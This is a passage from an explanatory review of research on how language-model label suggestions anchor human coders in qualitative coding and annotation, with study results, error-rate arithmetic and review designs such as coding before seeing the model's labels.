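| What was wrong with the figure | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| A spelling error, such as swapped digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the annotation rules | 31% |

A number with swapped digits doesn't match anything in the table, so anyone who checks can see the mistake. A number from the wrong column does appear in the table, but the column heading shows that it's the wrong one. To catch a figure that breaks the rules, a person has to understand which emissions count as a company's under those rules. Only four of the scored figures were wrong, so each percentage depends on very few tables, and one confusing table could have lowered the last percentage considerably.

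Most mistakes in interview coding are of this last type. For example, a model may label a passage about lost wages as *distance*. Because that code is in the codebook and the passage mentions a bus, the label won't look wrong to a reviewer who hasn't thought about the boundary between *distance* and *cost*.

People also spent about as long on tables with a wrong figure (54 seconds on average) as on tables with a right one (55 seconds). These averages would have been of little use to a project that looked for long pauses to find doubtful labels.

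### Did students accept more suggestions in a second round?

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) looked for change over a longer task. They asked 21 social science students to label tweets about the pandemic. The students decided whether each tweet mentioned measures against the spread of the virus and, if so, whether it supported them, opposed them or only commented on them. They got written guidelines but no other training. Each student labelled 100 tweets in each of two rounds, including 30 per round that experts had already labelled.

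Seven students saw no suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a German version of BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model, which the researchers had trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The last seven started with the same suggestions, but in the second round each student's model kept learning from that student's own labels.

| Group | Suggestions accepted, round 1 | Suggestions accepted, round 2 | Match with expert labels, round 1 | Match with expert labels, round 2 |
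|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | none shown | none shown | 74% | 68% |
| Fixed model | 73% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| Learning model | 68% | 69% | 84% | 82% |

The researchers reasoned that students who came to trust the model would accept more of its suggestions, including more of its mistakes. Acceptance stayed almost the same, so they concluded that the students remained critical.

This is better evidence than the experts' remarks because it comes from what the students did. But a student's acceptance rate could stay the same while her decisions got worse. If she accepted five more wrong suggestions in the second round and rejected five more right ones, the rate would not change. The expert-labelled tweets can't show whether this happened because they gave the students hardly any mistakes to miss. The model had learned from the same set of tweets, and its suggestions for them matched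 the experts' labels 94–97% of the time.

The model made many more mistakes on the other tweets. In an earlier test on tweets held back from training, it was right only 68% of the time. Students with the fixed model changed 99 of its "comment" labels to "unrelated". One of these labels was on a tweet joking that extraordinary times call for extraordinary measures, and that the Elbschlosskeller in Hamburg now had a working door lock. The word "measures" had probably misled the model. The policy experts had also complained about labels that a single word seemed to have triggered, and students with no special training repeatedly noticed the same problem.

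But the 99 corrections don't show how many similar mistakes the students left uncorrected. To count those, the researchers would have needed expert labels for the new tweets as well.

The averages also exclude one student in the group with the learning model, who spent less than a second per label on average and accepted almost every suggestion. Every other student took at least seven seconds per tweet. The researchers reasonably treated this student's labels as faulty and removed them, so the stable acceptance rates describe only students who were evidently still reading. A project that doesn't record times could easily keep such a person's labels.

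The six remaining students in that group grew less alike once their models began to learn from them. One accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted. The student who accepted the most had a model that had changed relatively little. A student who rarely corrects the model gives it little to learn from, so it keeps making much the same suggestions. A model that learns from its coder could therefore reinforce a compliant coder's habits, although six students are too few to show that this usually happens.

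### What did experienced researchers change?

Coding an interview leaves much more room for personal interpretation than picking one of four labels for a tweet. In *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2026) followed three experienced researchers as each used a customised chatbot to code an interview about teacher education in Ghana. The chatbot picked out the interviewee's exact phrases, turned them into short codes such as "Teaching beyond level", and then grouped the codes into themes. The researchers revised its output in a document that tracked every change.

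All three accepted the structure that the chatbot gave to the work and appreciated the time it saved. They objected when its codes lost the emotion or the context of what the interviewee had said:

- Coder 1 replaced "signals ethical concern" with "unprofessional", which she thought closer to how people would talk about a lecturer's behaviour.
- Coder 2 found a note about "time and effort" too neutral and changed it to "emotional labor and professional strain".
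- Coder 3 deleted the category "Professional (dis)engagement", because the lecturer was still doing the job under difficult conditions, and put "Professional challenges" in its place.

The coders trusted the exact phrases more than the chatbot's own wording. For example, Coder 3 was uneasy about the code "reinforcing dissatisfaction due to misfit" because the same passage could show unwillingness to adapt.

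Nyaaba and colleagues counted what each coder did:

| Action | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Coder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| New codes or quotes | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Deletions and changed categories | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewordings | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 8 |

Coders 1 and 2 look equally active only when comments are counted, and a comment can express approval without changing anything. Without comments, the three coders' totals are 5, 15 and 6. Most of Coder 2's changes were to the wording of the explanations beside the quotes, so they don't necessarily reflect 15 different readings of the interview. The coders also worked on different interviews, and some chatbot drafts may have needed more repair than others.

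These counts show that the researchers did not accept everything, but the study doesn't report what share they accepted. Five changes would be a quarter of 20 codes but only a twentieth of 100. Coders can also improve a model's suggestions without looking for what it missed. The three coders together added only five codes or quotes of their own, and the policy experts who started from a model's list of topics merged and deleted topics but seldom proposed new ones.

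Nyaaba and colleagues conclude that the researchers kept authority over the interpretation. In one place the text calls Coder 2 "Emmanuel", the first name of one of the study's authors, so the coders may not have been neutral about that conclusion.

### Can a model change codes that people have already chosen?

In *LLMCode*, Oksanen, Lucero and Hämäläinen (2025) observed influence more directly, because participants coded the texts before seeing any suggestions. Seven designers spent about 45 minutes coding interviews or other material by hand. They then chose some of their codings as examples for GPT-4o, which coded the remaining texts, and the screen showed its codes next to theirs. Over the next 45 minutes, they revised the examples and had the model code the remaining texts again.

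One designer removed her code "background info" from a passage when she noticed that the model had left the passage unmarked. In the next round, the model coded the same passage as "Participant Background", and she put her code back. She acknowledged that the model had influenced her. Since the passage was the same both times, at most one of her two changes can have improved the coding. A missing label can therefore influence a coder too, which would help explain why the analysts of school plans seemed to use fewer topics when the model used fewer.

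Other designers reacted differently. One considered the model's new codes "surprise" and "story" but wondered whether they added anything to her own codes for novelty and lore. Another had already coded the data herself and wasn't sure she wanted the model's codes in her framework at all.

Oksanen and colleagues conclude that the designers were as willing to adapt their own coding as to adjust the model, but they don't report how many codes the designers changed. The task also encouraged such changes, because the researchers asked the designers to improve two scores that measured how closely the model's coding matched theirs, and invited them to revise their own codes along the way. Copying the model's code would have raised the scores, so some of the changes may have been attempts to do well at the task, even if the designer who restored her code said the model had influenced her.

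This kind of two-way adjustment makes later agreement hard to interpret. For important projects, the researchers advise people to code a fresh set of texts after they finish adjusting the model, and to test the model on those. But by then the coder may have started to interpret texts in ways that match the model's output. High agreement on the new texts could mean that the adjustments brought the model's labels closer to the coder's judgments, that the coder's judgments shifted toward the labels, or both.

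### What people say and what their labels show

Many qualitative researchers say they don't trust AI-generated codes. In *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (2025), this lack of trust was one of the main reasons participants hesitated to use AI tools. In *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*, Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues (2026) had four researchers code a five-page interview by hand and then with a chatbot. The four researchers found the chatbot acceptable for picking out relevant passages but less dependable for labelling them, and on average they rated their trust in it at 3 out of 5.

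Statements like these help predict who will try a tool, but they are poor predictors of what happens to the labels. Only one of the four policy experts rated their trust in the model above neutral, but each expert's labels moved toward the model's. In the emissions experiment, attitudes did predict behaviour, but only as a difference between the averages of large groups, so a project leader can't use them to tell whether a particular sceptic on the team is checking the labels properly.

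*Tool Support for Human-AI Collaboration in Qualitative Data Analysis* (Gao, 2024) treats trust and reliance separately. In the main part of the study, 30 people coded texts at different levels of detail with the help of an AI. The study measured how much they relied on the AI's suggestions, asked how trustworthy and helpful they found them, and included coding without the AI for comparison. A design like this can show whether people who say they are cautious are also the ones whose labels change least.

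Without such a comparison, even an honest and attentive coder will tend to underestimate the model's influence. She remembers the suggestions she rejected, because she had to act on them, but she can't know which codes she would have chosen without any suggestions. The policy experts deleted more than a quarter of the topics that the model suggested, which must have felt like close scrutiny. But interviews with them could not have revealed which of the remaining topics they would have missed if they had worked alone.

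## When does following the model improve the coding?

The policy experts might have missed some of the topics they kept if they had worked alone. Unassisted coders get tired, skip codes and disagree with each other. A coder who moves toward a good model's labels can therefore end up with better codes, even if she moves further than the evidence justifies. Linguists made this case for machine suggestions decades before language models could code interviews.

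### Correcting a program's labels

In 1993, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz reported an experiment from the start of the Penn Treebank project. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics labelled the word classes in four texts by hand, then corrected a program's labels on four others.

| | Labelling by hand | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
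| Words on which two annotators disagreed | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Words labelled wrongly | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The disagreement rate for correcting the program's output falls to 3.5% if we exclude one text full of formulas, which the annotators had no rule for. The program alone got 9.6% of words wrong, so the annotators may have missed up to 40% of its mistakes, but they still did better than when they worked by hand.

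However, the experiment favoured correcting. The annotators had trained for 15 hours on correcting and only six on labelling by hand, and they always did the hand labelling first. The answer key may also have favoured correcting. It came from earlier labels in the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American texts, and Fort and Sagot (2010) mention in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* that the program had learned from the same collection. If the program and the key shared some questionable labels, an annotator who left those labels alone would have been scored as correct. When Berzak and colleagues had judges compare labels blind, the judges preferred the labels that had started with a person.

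Fort and Sagot ran an experiment with two annotators and several versions of a labelling program. The annotators first labelled 50 sentences by hand. Later they corrected the best program's labels on half of these sentences and a weak program's labels on the other half. The table shows their accuracy.

| | By hand | Correcting a program that is 96.4% accurate | By hand | Correcting a program that is 81.6% accurate |
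|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Annotator 2 | 94.1% | 97.1% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

Each half contained only about 500 words, so one percentage point is about five words. Still, the weak program made the better annotator worse, even though that annotator had already labelled the same sentences once. Fort and Sagot found the missed mistakes so obvious that they blamed a lapse in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated more when working by hand, but also thought that hand labelling made oversights more likely.

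The two annotators probably checked the weak program about equally well. If the program made its usual number of mistakes on these sentences, and every remaining error was one of those mistakes, Annotator 1 left 23% of them uncorrected and Annotator 2 left 26%. Annotator 1, who made few mistakes alone, was less accurate with the program, and Annotator 2 was slightly more accurate.

The type of error can also change even when accuracy doesn't. Annotator 1 was about equally accurate with and without the best program, but made more random mistakes when labelling by hand and more systematic ones when correcting the program's labels. A typical systematic mistake was labelling a past participle as an adjective, which the program also tended to do. In a study that counts codes, systematic mistakes could do more harm, because random ones partly cancel out.

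### What the saved time is worth

Both annotators needed about 2.5 minutes for ten sentences when they started from the best program's labels, compared with 7.5 and 11.5 minutes by hand. The program with 81.6% accuracy, trained on only 50 sentences, saved almost as much time. Fort and Sagot suggest that this is because people have to read each sentence anyway and only the correction time depends on the number of mistakes, so a better program saves little more once mistakes are fairly rare.

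The analysts of school plans saved no time, probably because most of their work was deciding what a passage was about. Suggestions should save more time when they replace manual steps. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people marked where events began and ended in surveillance-style videos and labeled them. They took an average of 146 seconds per video when an AI had already proposed segments and labels, and 190 seconds when it hadn't. *AnnoABSA* (2026) reports a time saving of about 30% for marking opinions about particular features of a product or service.

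A project can use the time a model saves to improve its labels. Mikulová and colleagues estimated that one pass over 2 million words of Czech would take 5,400 hours without any help and 3,400 hours with a parser and two other aids. The other aids were automatic checks for labels that break the annotation rules and a separate analysis of each sentence's meaning, which people had made earlier. The parser mainly saved time, while the other two aids together raised accuracy from 95.0% to 96.6% when annotators corrected the parser's output and from 94.5% to 96.8% when they worked from scratch.

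### When the model is right and when it is wrong

In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how crowd workers responded to language models' suggestions. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the model's label, and a third saw the text, the label and the model's explanation for it. The workers judged how two sentences were logically related in one task and identified the position a text took on an issue in another.

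Megagon Labs reports that in its experiment, when the model was right, seeing its label made people more accurate, and adding an explanation made them more accurate still. When the model was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and an explanation made no further difference. Overall, people judged the sentence pairs most accurately with both a label and an explanation. When they judged positions on an issue, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, so the gains and losses may have roughly cancelled out.

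An explanation might not protect people from accepting a wrong label, since a model can give plausible reasons for one. Si, Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, in which 80 crowd workers checked factual claims. Those who read a model's explanations were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they relied too heavily on wrong explanations.

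Wang and colleagues propose that people relabel only the texts whose labels get the lowest scores from a second model, the verifier. This directs people's effort to where it is most needed. But if the verifier works well, many of the labels they see will be wrong, and wrong labels make people less accurate.

### How much undercorrection cancels the benefit?

Suppose a model is right on 80% of passages and a coder working alone is right on 75%. Let *u* again be her undercorrection rate and *o* her overcorrection rate. If she always finds the right code when she changes a wrong suggestion, then

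accuracy with suggestions = 0.8(1 − o) + 0.2(1 − u) = 1 − 0.8o − 0.2u

The suggestions stop helping her when this falls to 0.75, which happens when

0.8o + 0.2u = 0.25

If the coder never changes a right suggestion, she benefits from the model no matter how many wrong suggestions she fails to correct. Even if she accepted every suggestion without reading the passages, she would be right on 80% of them, five points better than when she worked carefully alone. She can fall below 80% only if she changes some right suggestions.

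| Wrong suggestions she leaves in place | Right suggestions she can change before she does worse than alone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 75% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 6% |

The model is right four times as often as it is wrong, so each percentage point of overcorrection lowers this coder's accuracy four times as much as a point of undercorrection does.

The suggestions can also improve her accuracy even when her review makes the project's labels worse. If she corrects half of the wrong suggestions but changes 15% of the right ones, she reaches 78% accuracy. That is better than the 75% she reaches on her own, but worse than the 80% the project would have got by using the model's labels unreviewed.

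By contrast, a coder who is more accurate than the model can do worse with its suggestions than without them. If she is right on 90% of passages working alone, her accuracy falls below that once she fails to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions, even if she never changes a right one. The same limit applies to the first coder if a verifier sends her only doubtful labels, half of which are wrong, and she would still be right on 75% of those passages working alone.

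Ideally, a coder would keep the model's correct labels and catch its mistakes. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) suggests how much this could improve accuracy. GPT-4 labeled 83.6% of items correctly and the best result from crowd workers was 81.5%, but two of the eight methods for combining GPT-4's labels with the crowd's reached 87.0% and 87.5%. Combining labels helps only if people and the model make different mistakes, so a coder who copies the model's mistakes removes that advantage.

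### Who decides which code is right?

These calculations require a right answer for every passage. In qualitative coding, researchers usually treat the codes that trained people agree on as the right answer, but the blind comparison by Liu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that standard. The judge preferred people's codes by 51.5% to 48.5%, a difference well within what chance would produce.

The near tie depends on which models are included. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, Gemini 3.5 Flash 58% and GPT-5.5 49%. Together these three won 55%, while GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 together won only 39%. Neither of the two leading models was significantly ahead of people, but GPT-4o was significantly behind. Several of the anchoring experiments used GPT-4o or related models, so the coders in them may have had less reason to follow suggestions than coders do now.

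Differences between codes were larger. For each code, Liu and colleagues looked at cases in which only one of the two sets contained it and counted how often the judge preferred that set. They concluded that models handled 12 codes better than people did, while 15 codes required people. They thought that models could handle another six with little or no review and help with 16 more.

| Code | Judge preferred the set with the code when a model had applied it | Judge preferred the set with the code when a person had applied it |
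|---|---|---|
| Inquiry and deep questions | 65% | 23% |
| Research and source analysis | 62% | 33% |
| Multimedia use for instruction | 35% | 71% |
| Tiered scaffolding (support at different levels) | 27% | 86% |
| Generating summative assessments (such as final exams) | 21% | 75% |

Liu and colleagues think the codes that require human coders depend on a teacher's unstated intentions. For example, a teacher who requests a quiz may not say whether it is for practice or a final grade. On the codes where models did better, the judge often concluded that human coders had left out a code that applied.

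If coders who see a model's suggestions start using both *inquiry and deep questions* and *tiered scaffolding* more often, both changes look harmful when compared with what people agree on without suggestions. According to the judge, though, the first would usually be an improvement and the second a mistake. Distance from the human consensus can therefore show that suggestions changed the codes, but not that they made them worse.

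The lists of 12 and 15 codes are much less certain than this general point. The judge compared whole sets of codes, so a code could win because of the others in its set. Half of the codes had about 18 disputed cases or fewer, and with so many codes, some probably ended up on the wrong list by chance.

The judge may also have generally preferred larger sets of codes. The three strongest models applied between 1.6 and 2.1 codes per message, compared with 1.5 for people, while GPT-4o, which did badly, left 41% of messages without any code. But that preference can't explain why the judge so often rejected the models' additions on the 15 codes that required people. The judge also hadn't taken part in the coders' calibration, so some decisions may reflect a different convention rather than a better reading.

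### When more than one reading is right

Some passages have no single right code. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tutor's hint that one experienced teacher sees as good support and another as giving away the answer. Both readings are defensible. A team that discusses the hint until everyone agrees may remove a real ambiguity from the data.

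The break-even calculation doesn't account for passages with more than one acceptable code. Suppose that ten unassisted coders split six to four between *distance* and *cost* on the passage about the man and his bus, and that all ten choose *distance* after seeing the model's suggestion. If both codes are acceptable, accuracy is 100% before and after, and both *u* and *o* are zero. Yet the coded data no longer show that lost wages were part of the problem. If only *distance* counts as right, the calculated accuracy even rises from 60% to 100%.

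Researchers who want to keep legitimate differences still have to remove plain mistakes. Zuo, Plank and Peng, in *EVADE*, point out that mistakes are hard to separate from legitimate differences when several labels are valid. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a method in which annotators first explain their labels and then judge whether each explanation supports its label. In the clinic example, "he lost a morning's pay" would support *cost*, but nothing in the passage would support *distrust*. The method takes a lot of work, since 500 items produced 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgements.

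Gutiérrez and colleagues looked for a loss of variety in their video experiment, where people had to decide whether an event was normal or abnormal. They measured variety with entropy, which is zero when everyone uses the same label and rises as labels become more mixed:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here *p(c)* is the share of the video's time segments with label *c*, across all annotators. Annotators agreed more overall when they had suggestions, but the average entropy of their labels changed only slightly. The researchers think the suggestions mostly helped people agree on when events started and ended. Small disagreements about timing, such as whether a scuffle began at second 40 or second 43, don't need to be preserved.

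The entropy results don't rule out anchoring on the labels themselves. Average entropy can stay the same if suggestions make the labels less varied in some videos and more varied in others. Entropy also ignores which labels people use. Suppose five annotators label a whole video "normal" and one labels it all "abnormal". If suggestions reversed that split, the entropy would be identical, although most annotators would have changed their minds.

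## Do warnings, revision and group discussion loosen the first suggestion?

A team that worries its coders have kept some of the model's wrong labels could warn them about anchoring, have someone review the labels again, or have the coders meet to discuss them. Whether these steps help depends on whether they bring in new information or a different reading. A coder who never saw the label may read the passage differently, but a second reviewer who sees the same passage and label has little that the first one lacked.

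### Telling people about the bias

Akter and colleagues tested a warning on the analysts of school improvement plans. In one condition, they showed a prominent paragraph with the model's suggestions. In it, they explained anchoring bias, mentioned evidence that model suggestions cause it, and asked the analysts to be "extra critical".

| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and a warning |
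|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Share of the model's topics that analysts also chose | 68% | 84% | 83% |
| Share of the analysts' topics that the model also chose | 55% | 69% | 67% |
| Kappa between analysts, first pair | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Kappa between analysts, second pair | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning made almost no difference to agreement with the model. By the adoption formula used earlier, it is as if the analysts had adopted 37 of every 100 suggestions outright instead of 41. This isn't very surprising, because the analysts were warned that some suggestions might mislead them but not which ones. A coder who sees *distance* beside the passage about the bus can look critically for evidence of distance, find the mention of the bus and feel that she has checked the label.

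The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, though. Every analyst worked through the warned plans last, so any growing comfort with the suggestions could have hidden some of the warning's effect. One of the five analysts in these results had also read the warning in the first stage, before working with unwarned suggestions in the second.

The fixed order also makes the higher speed hard to interpret. Akter and colleagues suspect that the warned analysts worked faster because they relied on the suggestions, but by then the analysts also had the most practice. In the first stage, where each analyst worked in only one condition, the warned pair took about two minutes less per plan than the unassisted pair. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

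There is one hint that the warning helped. Adding up the estimates for all 13 topics, as before, gives 1.99 topics per section for warned analysts, 1.66 for unwarned analysts and 1.92 for unassisted ones. Perhaps the warning stopped analysts from leaving out topics just because the model had left them out. But none of the differences for single topics was significant, and if the warned analysts had added many topics of their own, the share of their topics that the model also chose should have fallen by more than two points.

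In the first stage, the warned and unwarned pairs shared practically the same proportion of their topics with the model's list. The warned pair shared 7 of its 11 topics, and the unwarned pair shared 5 of its 8 if near-identical names are included. Under a strict count, the unwarned pair shared only 3, which makes the warning seem to have backfired. The warned pair still kept 7 of the model's 8 topics, so it must have kept at least one of the two that all six analysts later rejected as too broad.

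### What discussion added to the lists

In both experiments with experts, everyone met at the end of the first stage to agree on a joint list of topics. Both joint lists differed considerably from the model's.

| Topics on the joint list | Indian AI policy | School plans |
|---|---|---|
| Matching one of the model's topics | 8 | 4 |
| Part of a broader model topic | 2 | 4 |
| Combining several of the model's topics | 5 | 0 |
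| Missing from the model's list | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 13 |

The two pairs of policy experts brought lists of 27 and 12 topics to their meeting. Five topics were on both lists, and the experts cut the combined 34 to 20. They kept policing and surveillance, which was missing from the model's list. Choi and colleagues report that the experts "adamantly defended" it, although it covered only 6% of the material they had read. The five topics missing from the model's list each covered between 2% and 7% of the other four interviews, which the experts coded without suggestions. Coders with only the model's list would have had no code for those passages.

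The analysts of school plans added topics such as attendance and classroom environment. They also split broad topics, for example by separating academic assessments from academic goals.

In both meetings, some participants had made their lists without the model. The policy experts who defended the five missing topics could do so because the unassisted pair had found them. So the meetings show that discussion can recover what the model left out if someone in the group worked independently, but not that it would do so if everyone had started from the model's list.

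A fair test of group discussion would compare groups where everyone had seen the suggestions with groups where nobody had. The closest evidence comes from the assisted policy experts, who cut their 20 topics to 12 when they discussed them as a pair. One pair can't establish much, but their discussion didn't restore the five missing topics.

The joint lists also kept more of the model's work than the topic names suggest. The analysts of school plans rejected the model's topic "School Improvement Planning" but took most of the definition of their own topic, "Academic Goals", from it. Coders rely on the definition to decide whether a topic applies, so a team that wants an independent codebook would have to rewrite the definitions as well as the names.

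### Discussing single passages

Once a codebook exists, teams usually discuss the passages on which coders disagree. Coders who see the same suggestions disagree on fewer passages. If two reviewers each independently accept half of the wrong suggestions, they both accept the same quarter of them, and the team never discusses that quarter. The share is higher if both reviewers tend to accept the same wrong suggestions.

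Gao and colleagues hoped their coding tool would instead prepare coders better for discussion. They expected a coder who saw an unfamiliar code among the suggestions to realise that her partner might read the text differently. That can happen only if she treats the code as a rival interpretation rather than simply using it.

Discussion can do more when the team also considers the model's reasons. In *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*, Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues searched interviews with artists for meaningful relationships built on a shared interest in the arts. Two researchers coded ten interview segments on their own, then compared their codes with GPT-4o's labels and its explanation for each. GPT-4o had labeled one friendship that both researchers had left out, between an interviewee and a school janitor who both loved poetry. The researchers disagreed at first about whether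 it should count, but the model's explanation persuaded them to broaden their definition.

In another segment, two mentors had bonded over their passion for arts mentoring. GPT-4o excluded the segment on the grounds that a passion for mentoring isn't a passion for the arts. The researchers discussed this argument, rejected it and changed the model's instructions. After three rounds, the labels on all ten segments matched.

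The researchers did not simply defer to the model, but they had their own codes to defend, unlike a reviewer in a model-first workflow. No comparison team worked on the same segments without GPT-4o's reasons, so we can't tell whether the janitor decision corrected an oversight or stretched the definition to fit the model.

### Going through the labels again

A second pass over the same suggestions mainly adds fresh attention, so it should catch slips well but do much less about wrong labels that look right. If two reviewers in a row each caught errors at the rates seen in the emissions experiment, 3% of the spelling errors would remain, compared with 48% of the errors that broke the annotation rules. These estimates are optimistic, because the errors the first reviewer missed are probably the more convincing ones.

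In a study by Nyaaba and colleagues, experienced researchers revised a chatbot's codes for interviews about teacher education. Whenever a code conflicted with a coder's own interpretation, they kept the coder's interpretation. This rule protects against suggestions that seem wrong to the coder, but not against one that has already shaped her interpretation, because then she sees no conflict.

Second passes are more informative when the first drafts are independent. Berzak and colleagues had reviewers check drafts that people had made separately and from scratch. Agreement rose on word classes and on full grammatical labels (a word's head and its relation to that head), where it went from 88.3% to 90.3%. The same rise would have been ambiguous if everyone had corrected the same parser's output.

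Adjudication, in which one person settles disputed labels, also depends on annotators first labeling independently. The expert who adjudicated disagreements in *WhoSaidIt* could find both the annotators' mistakes and the model's because the annotators had judged the texts before seeing the model's labels. If they had reviewed the model's labels instead, they would have agreed with many of its mistakes, which might then never have reached the expert.

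Using a second language model as the adjudicator doesn't prevent anchoring if that model sees the first label. GPT-4.1 moved toward wrong earlier labels when it classified business messages, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* cites research in which the usual remedies did little to reduce anchoring in language models.

### When should approval count as evidence?

Every approval makes a label look more reliable, but a team can be badly wrong about how much. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a method for deciding what to do with a label when reviewers may share a bias. After each check, the method chooses one of five actions:

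- accept the label
- ask another reviewer whether the label is right
- get a new label, which replaces the old one if they differ
- send the item to an arbiter for a final decision
- leave the item unresolved

The clinic study shows why asking more reviewers may not help. The model labelled 60 passages *distance*. By Ana's codes, 45 of these labels were right, 12 should have been *cost* and 3 should have been *distrust*. If reviewers approved 80% of right labels and only 20% of wrong ones, a few approvals would be strong evidence that a label was right. But the 12 *cost* passages, which are about lost wages, also mention a long journey, so suppose that reviewers approve 80% of those *distance* labels too, and 20% of the other three wrong ones. More approvals would then not help separate the 12 wrong labels from the 45 right ones.

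| Reviewers who have all approved the label | Chance that it is right if they rarely approve wrong labels | Chance that it is right if the journey misleads them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 92% | 78% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 79% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 79% |

In the last column, extra reviewers only weed out the three *distrust* passages. They approve the 12 lost-wages passages as readily as the 45 correct ones, so the chance that an approved label is right can never rise above 45/57, or 79%. A new label from someone who hasn't seen the suggestion would be more useful. Suppose this coder would choose *distance* for 80% of the 45 passages, a quarter of the 12 and none of the other three. If her label matches the model's, the chance that it is right is 36/39, or 92%.

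In Yang and colleagues' general model, the probability of approval rises with a score, which is *w* for a right label and −*w* for a wrong one. A shared bias in favour of the label adds *d* to the score. If *d* = 2*w*, a wrong label with the bias scores −*w* + 2*w* = *w*, the same as a right label without it, so nobody can tell the two apart from the reviews, however many there are. If *d* is larger than *w*, someone who treats the reviews as independent will eventually become certain of a wrong label.

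To avoid this, the method tracks how likely each combination is, such as "wrong label, bias present". It then calculates outcomes several steps ahead and selects the action with the lowest expected loss, counting both the effort of further checks and the harm from a wrong label.

The researchers tested it on 40 factual claims, using language models as the reviewers. They gave a background note that could be misleading to the models that checked or replaced labels, but the arbiter looked up its own evidence. One claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The first label, "refuted", was right. The note gave the date as 22 September, so a reviewer rejected the label and the replacement was "supported". The method estimated a 76% chance that the new label was right but still sent the claim to the arbiter, which restored the correct label.

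The researchers' method got all 40 final labels right. A version that treated reviews as independent got one wrong but spent a third less on checks. The simple rule of getting a new label and calling the arbiter if it differed from the first also produced no mistakes, but cost 44% more. When the researchers lowered the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, their method did worse than a simplified version.

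Their analyses of existing data may be more useful to someone planning a review. In one set of deliberately misleading comparisons, later judgements supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so paying for them did not help to identify errors. In another dataset, later judgements did help to identify wrong labels, but the replacement labels were wrong more often than the originals.

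Few coding teams could use the full method. It handles only two possible labels, and the researchers estimated the strength of the bias from 16 claims with known answers. Interview studies rarely have known answers. The reasoning behind the method still applies to human reviewers. A team that can collect five more judgements on a doubtful code will probably learn more from a few people who haven't seen the suggestion than from five who have.

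### Showing a second opinion with the first

A project could change what people see instead of repairing the labels afterwards. If the screen showed both *distance* and *cost* beside the passage about the bus, Ana would have to compare them and could hardly overlook the lost wages.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is the closest test of this idea, although its tasks involved prediction rather than coding. The 348 participants made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then read the predictions and explanations of one, three or five AI advisers and made a final decision. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, but the advisers often disagreed on individual cases.

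Small panels of advisers led to more accurate decisions than a single adviser, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. People relied too much on the advice when nearly all the advisers agreed. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to follow the advice.

This is encouraging for showing one alternative code, and less so for showing a long list. But Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately chose advisers that made different predictions. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a second model might repeat the code *distance*, and the apparent consensus could strengthen the anchoring. Asking one model for its two most plausible codes might work better. The participants also made their own predictions before seeing any advice, so the experiment didn't test whether an alternative would help someone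 who sees the suggestions first.

There is even less evidence about the effect of showing the model's confidence. Some users of Gao and colleagues' tool felt drawn to codes with high confidence scores, but every version that offered suggestions also displayed scores, so the effect of the scores alone is unknown. Scores could direct annotators' attention to doubtful labels, but a high score could also make a wrong label harder to reject.

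No one seems to have tested, in a coding task, what happens when the screen also shows a reason against the suggested code. For the passage about the bus, the reason could be as short as "he also says he loses a morning's pay". Unlike a general warning, this would show Ana which sentence to reread.

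## Does it help to code first and see the model's labels afterwards?

A coder can't be anchored by a label she hasn't seen. If Ana records her own code for the passage about the bus before the screen shows *distance*, the team knows what she thought without the model, and it can still use the model to catch what she missed. The full procedure has four steps:

1. The coder reads a batch of passages and records a code for each. The software saves these codes so that nobody can overwrite them.
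2. The model codes the same passages without access to the coder's codes.
3. The software shows the coder the model's codes. She keeps or changes her own, and a log stores both versions.
4. Where the two still differ, an adjudicator picks a code, preferably without knowing which one came from the model.

Working in batches matters because a coder who sees the model's label after every passage soon learns how the model uses the code *distance* and may begin to use it the same way.

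A model that has seen Ana's code can't give a proper second opinion on it, because models can anchor too. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had some doctors paste their own diagnoses into a chatbot based on GPT-4, which was instructed to analyse the case independently. The chatbot's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases, compared with 1 of 29 when the chatbot answered first.

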